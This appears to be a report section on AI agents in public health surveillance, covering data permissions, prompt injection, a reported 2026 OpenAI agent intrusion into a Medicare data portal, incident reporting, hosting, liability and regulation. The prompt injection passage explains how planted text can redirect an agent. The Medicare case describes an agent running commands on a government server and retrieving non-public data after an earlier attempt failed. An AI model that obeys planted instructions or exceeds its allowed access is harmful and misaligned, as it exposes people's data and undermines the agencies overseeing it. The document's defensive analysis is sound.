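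## Data access, legal duties and responsibility

A reviewer can stop a bad draft only if the system waits for the review. An agent with permission to send email could send a false measles alert before anyone reads it, and an agent that can open case records could expose them while it is still drafting. A more accurate model makes both errors rarer, but the damage they can do depends on which data and tools the health agency lets the agent use.

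### What each permission adds

Suppose the health department gives its measles agents more access step by step.

| The agent may | What an error can then do |
|---|---|
| Read public web pages | Put a false statement in a draft |
| Read weekly case totals | Identify a patient in a village with one case |
| Open individual case records | Expose names, addresses and diagnoses |
| Query outside services | Give a patient's details to another organisation |
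| Change the case database | Corrupt the counts that everyone else uses |
| Send letters and alerts | Keep healthy children out of school |

An agent can disclose personal health details through the queries it sends to outside services, and this risk is easy to overlook. If it searches the web for "measles, girl aged 7" and the name of her school, the search company receives those details even if the search finds nothing.

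An agent's login determines how many people's records it can expose. An agent investigating eleven sick pupils at a school needs only eleven records, but if it borrows an analyst's login, it may be able to open all 400,000 in the database. One badly written query could then copy thousands of them into messages to other agents. The department could instead issue a temporary key that opens only the school's records for that month.

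*Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 articles and describes a related weakness, in which one agent may encrypt all its data but the next passes that data to an outside service with poor protection. The review also collects proposals for *tiered autonomy*, which gives agents more freedom where an error would do little harm and staff could undo it. Agents could draft documents and look things up on their own, a person would confirm their interpretations, and anything that affects safety would need explicit authorisation. Under this scheme, the measles system could write the letter to parents and fill in the addresses, but a person would have to send it.

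The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, gives stricter advice to individuals. In August 2026, it advised them to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and have a person approve and monitor what they do (ASD, 2026). Most case investigation would not count as low-risk and non-sensitive.

### Text that an agent mistakes for instructions

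A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. Developers mark which part is which and train the model to follow the marking, but the model doesn't always do so. If a web page contains a sentence addressed to AI systems, an agent that reads the page may act on it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection* when somebody plants the sentence deliberately. It can also happen by accident, for example if a newspaper asks readers to send details of new cases to its editor and an agent sends them.

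An agent that screens news has to read text from strangers, which may contain planted instructions. Filters catch some of these, but an agency can't be sure they catch them all, so it should also limit what the agent can do if it follows one. A leak requires outside text, access to private records and a way to send data out. In the measles system, the news agent would have access to the web and the records agent to private records, but neither would have both. They would exchange only fixed fields, such as disease, place and number. Planted instructions could still make the news agent report a false outbreak, but it couldn't send anyone a child's record.

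This is a good reason to divide work among agents, and the accuracy comparisons don't measure it. The benefit disappears if the orchestrator forwards free text from one agent to another, because that text can include the planted sentence.

### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was not a public health tool, to research medical spending, and was running it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

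The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, created a small test file on the server and retrieved non-public statistics. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), the data were aggregated, and the government also believes that the agent reached no personal data.

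| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |

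(Some reports date the breach to 18 June, as it still was in the United States, and Infobae dates its discovery to 11 August.)

OpenAI found the breach while searching old training and evaluation runs, after its agents attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the Australian breaches in late September. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at the start of his evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

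Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it told anyone, but now thought it better to share partial information early. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had entered at least five Australian government websites, and that the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents did things their users never intended. Kwon said the email went to a general inbox because staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI has since begun monitoring models in real time during tests, and it told the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours.

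On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks AI incidents. Infobae goes further, reporting that the government will make immediate reporting compulsory. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) confirms that the recommendations create no reporting rule and set no start date. The government also plans an AI safety regulator, according to Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026), and legislation in 2027. Until then, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose AI safety incidents, according to the Czech trade magazine Computertrends'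 *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

### Detection comes before notification

Of the 83 days before OpenAI's email, 54 passed before the company had documented the breach. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened those 54 days. The EU has such a deadline. Fortune (2026) reports that developers of the most powerful general models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most serious, and that no US law requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents. A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before the email. But the report would have gone to a regulator, not necessarily to Services Australia, and an intrusion into aggregated statistics might not count as a serious incident.

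Services Australia didn't find the breach itself, and Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered without the email. He called the breach "not super-sophisticated". Health agencies therefore need to prepare for other people's agents even if they run none of their own. They can retire old portals, keep non-public files off publicly accessible servers, and set alarms for unusual requests.

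The email then sat unread for 35 and a half hours because staff checked that inbox once a day. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that the time between someone detecting a vulnerability and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics. If he is right, a daily check is too slow. Forwarding such emails to whoever is on duty would take little effort.

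The case also exposes a weakness in tiered autonomy. The proposals that Xie and colleagues describe treat looking up information as low-risk and reversible. The Medicare agent was looking up information, but nobody can undo the copying of a file. An agency should set the level of autonomy by what the agent can access, regardless of what the task is called. It can also test a research agent on a copy of a website that denies its request, and check whether the agent stops and tells a person, as it should.

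### Cloud and local models

An agency can rent a model that runs on a vendor's computers or run one on its own.

| | Vendor's cloud | Agency's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Records leave the agency under a contract | Records stay inside unless an agent sends them out |
| Version | The vendor decides how long a version is available | The agency can keep the same model indefinitely |
| Audit | The vendor holds some of the logs | The agency can log everything, but must build the system and read the logs |
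| Security | The vendor protects the model, and the agency its own accounts | The agency protects both |

Privacy is the main argument for local hosting. Sblendorio, Dentamaro and colleagues (2026) qualify this in *Cloud-Based and Locally Deployed Language Models in Nursing and Health Care*, writing that local models preserve privacy "at least during the inference phase", when the model answers questions. Xie and colleagues warn that language models can memorise personal health information during training and repeat it later. A registry that fine-tunes a text-writing model on its own case notes should therefore protect the model as carefully as the notes and be cautious about sharing it with another registry. A classifier that returns only a tumour code reveals far less personal information.

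Version control matters most after a failure. Eight months after a missed outbreak, investigators will want to run the discarded article through the same system again. They can do this with a local model if the agency has kept the model, the prompts and the surrounding software. The Seattle filter gave different answers in Kentucky after routine updates to the software around it, even though the filter itself hadn't changed.

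In the Medicare case, OpenAI had records of what its agent did in June, but nobody found the breach in them until August. According to Information Age, the company now spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing around 50 petabytes of data. A health department would have far fewer logs, but also far fewer people to read them. It could set up automatic alerts for a few defined events, such as an agent opening 500 records in an hour or trying a second route after a refusal.

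A locally hosted agent can still follow instructions planted in text, search the web for a patient's name or send a wrong letter. Local hosting also doesn't make a model refuse harmful requests. Sblendorio and colleagues tested 17 models from March 2025 on support for nurses who care for people with inflammatory bowel disease. Eleven failed the safety stage, including both small models that the team ran locally. One of these, Qwen2.5-14B, failed to resist even openly harmful requests, as did three cloud models. The test shows that an agency hosting its own model has to check for itself whether the model refuses harmful requests. It can't show that local models are less safe in general, because it included only two and all 17 models are now old.

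The on-premise medical agents described earlier were about as accurate as a leading cloud model, so agencies need not choose between the two based on accuracy. An agency with nobody to install security updates may still be safer with a cloud vendor.

### Who answers for a wrong alert or a missed outbreak

If the false measles alert closes a school, several organisations will have contributed to the closure. Xie and colleagues describe this as a problem of "many hands", because no single party controlled the whole result. Existing liability rules mostly assume that investigators can trace harm to one person or product. The 21 articles Xie and colleagues review mostly concern clinical care, and eight are themselves reviews. They describe what ethicists and lawyers expect to go wrong, and there are few court decisions to check those expectations against.

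One proposal in the review is that vendors answer for technical accuracy within stated limits while clinicians keep final authority. That works reasonably well for a wrong alert, but a reviewer has no authority over a story that never arrives. A fairer division would follow what each party controls:

| Party | Answers for a wrong alert if | Answers for a missed outbreak if |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | It knew that the model often turns "suspected" into "confirmed" and didn't disclose this | It claimed good results in a language it had barely tested |
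| Vendor of the system | Its records had no field for who made the diagnosis | Its update discarded articles that name no district |
| Health agency | It let the agent send alerts without approval | It never audited the discarded stories |
| Reviewer | They had the time and the source, and didn't open it | They saw the story and dismissed it without good reason |

No law divides responsibility in exactly this way, so an agency would have to write it into contracts and job descriptions. Otherwise the reviewer will probably get most of the blame, because only their name is on the alert. Reviewers may even accept the blame. In research by Yousefi and colleagues, cited by Xie and colleagues, people working with confident AI agents credited the system for successes and blamed themselves for failures.

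No official signs off on a missed outbreak. The agency could make a named official responsible for recall (the share of real outbreaks the system detects), with a budget to audit discarded news stories and a duty to publish the results.

Dividing responsibility for an error requires evidence of how it happened. Xie and colleagues recommend a log that records each agent's identity and role, its inputs, outputs and confidence, which agent used the output next, and whether a person intervened. In the measles case, the log would show which agent introduced the wrong count and which agents relied on it. The log has to be hard to alter, since everyone who might be at fault has a reason to change it. It would also contain patients' details, so the agency must restrict who can read it.

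Contracts should also cover incidents. An agency could require its vendor to phone a named duty officer within 48 hours of discovering a problem, give notice before changing a model, and keep logs for several years.

### The rules in force

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. In health, these include AI in medical devices that need outside certification, decisions by public authorities on who is eligible for healthcare, emergency triage, and assessments of the health risk posed by someone entering a country. The developer of such a system must manage risks throughout its life, control the quality of its data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after release.

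Most of these duties don't apply yet. A law in force since July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

*Harnessing the power of artificial intelligence for disease-surveillance purposes* (Tornimbene, Leiva Rioja and colleagues, 2025), a report of a WHO forum, describes a Greek system that sorted arriving travellers during the COVID-19 pandemic into high risk, low risk and low information to decide whom to test. A similar system built today would probably be high-risk under the Act, because it assesses individuals at a border. News screening, cancer coding for statistics, situation reports and forecasts of a district's cases aren't on the Act's list, but data protection law still applies wherever they use personal data.

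US federal agencies follow a similar distinction. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, health or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems, unless they granted a waiver.

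CDC's *AI Strategy*, which covers 2026 to 2030, lists this memorandum among the directives it follows. The strategy treats AI systems in CDC's own network as federal information systems, which brings them under federal security law. The Privacy Act and other federal laws govern personal information in them, and HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical records, applies to some health data. CDC also plans to control outside vendors' AI in proportion to the risk. The strategy gives no error limits or audit schedule for particular uses.

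An agent that summarises research for a CDC expert is unlikely to count as high-impact, because the expert makes the decision. The same is probably true of a news filter, although it determines which outbreaks the experts can consider. Both sets of rules focus on decisions about people, who can object to those decisions. When a filter misses an outbreak, the people harmed have no decision to appeal and may never learn that a newspaper had reported the first cases.

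State and local agencies have fewer rules to follow. The federal memorandum doesn't bind them, and HIPAA often doesn't cover a department's surveillance work. The Network for Public Health Law's *AI in Public Health Data Modernization* (2026) describes their legal environment as opaque and confusing, with no comprehensive federal AI law and federal efforts to limit state regulation. CDC offers guidance, but the Network expects the best-resourced departments to be best able to use it.

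In ASTHO's survey of state and territorial agencies, 23 followed a statewide AI policy, five had written their own, four were writing one and 11 had none. The policies most often covered data governance, privacy and security (26 agencies), followed by evaluation and accountability (19), the selection and testing of uses (17) and bias (11). ASTHO's percentages for these subjects imply a total of 32 agencies, so they evidently include the four still writing a policy. An agency whose policy doesn't cover evaluation can comply with it without measuring how many outbreaks its software misses.

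Ten of the agencies used consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT. ASTHO says these are for non-sensitive work, but keeping to that limit depends on every employee recognising sensitive data before pasting it in.

### Public trust

Surveillance depends on people answering a contact tracer's questions, seeing a doctor and believing warnings. *Beyond chatbots* (Suraj, Jenifer and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article, calls trust part of public health infrastructure. Suppose 100 measles patients would normally name ten contacts each. If one in five refuses for fear that an AI system will pass the names on, the health department loses 200 contacts, however accurate its software is.

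In an August 2026 JWS Research survey cited by The Straits Times, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, while 28% were conflicted and 10% unsure. People answered before they knew about the Medicare breach, so repeating the survey with the same wording could show whether the breach changed their minds. The question was about AI in general, not its use by health departments, and someone who distrusts AI companies might still accept software that helps a local epidemiologist read the news.

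Health agencies seem less worried. Only six of those in ASTHO's survey (14%) named a lack of public trust in AI as a barrier, while 28 named a lack of guidance. They may be right about their current uses, which are mostly administrative and rarely visible to the public. Public trust would matter more for agents that open case records or write to parents, and a department could ask residents about those uses before introducing them.

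### Languages and regions

A system can also treat people unequally even when it keeps their data private. Tornimbene and colleagues warn that AI training data come mostly from the Global North, and that developers have so far lacked protocols for places where data are scarce. They do not measure the effect in their report.

The existing measurements are hard to interpret. Health Sentinel's classifiers scored about as well in 12 other languages as in English, but the test articles were evidently machine translations. Zhou and colleagues' models for social media, and GPT-4o, scored higher on the tasks in other languages than on the English ones. But the tasks were different, so the scores don't show that the models understand other languages better. A fairer test would run the system on English-language and local-language newspaper articles about the same outbreaks and compare the results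 outbreak by outbreak.

High overall recall can hide poor recall in minority languages. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outbreak stories are in a country's main language, where recall is 95%, and 100 are in minority languages, where it is 50%. Overall recall is 90.5%. If recall in the minority languages fell to 20%, overall recall would still be 87.5%, and a manager who watched only the overall figure might not notice that the system was missing four in five minority-language stories. Agencies should therefore report recall for each language, using at least 100 test stories in each.

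Purpose-built tools can help in places with few specialists. Tornimbene and colleagues describe Antibiogo, a free phone app from Médecins Sans Frontières that works offline and helps technicians read antibiotic resistance tests where there is no microbiologist. The technician makes the final judgement, and countries can add the results to their surveillance data, which can be used to train later models.

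The Greek border system selected travellers for testing if they seemed likely to be infected or if it had too little information to judge, and the results improved its later predictions. A news-screening team could divide its reading time the same way, using some hours for the highest-scoring stories and some for discarded stories in the languages it has tested least.
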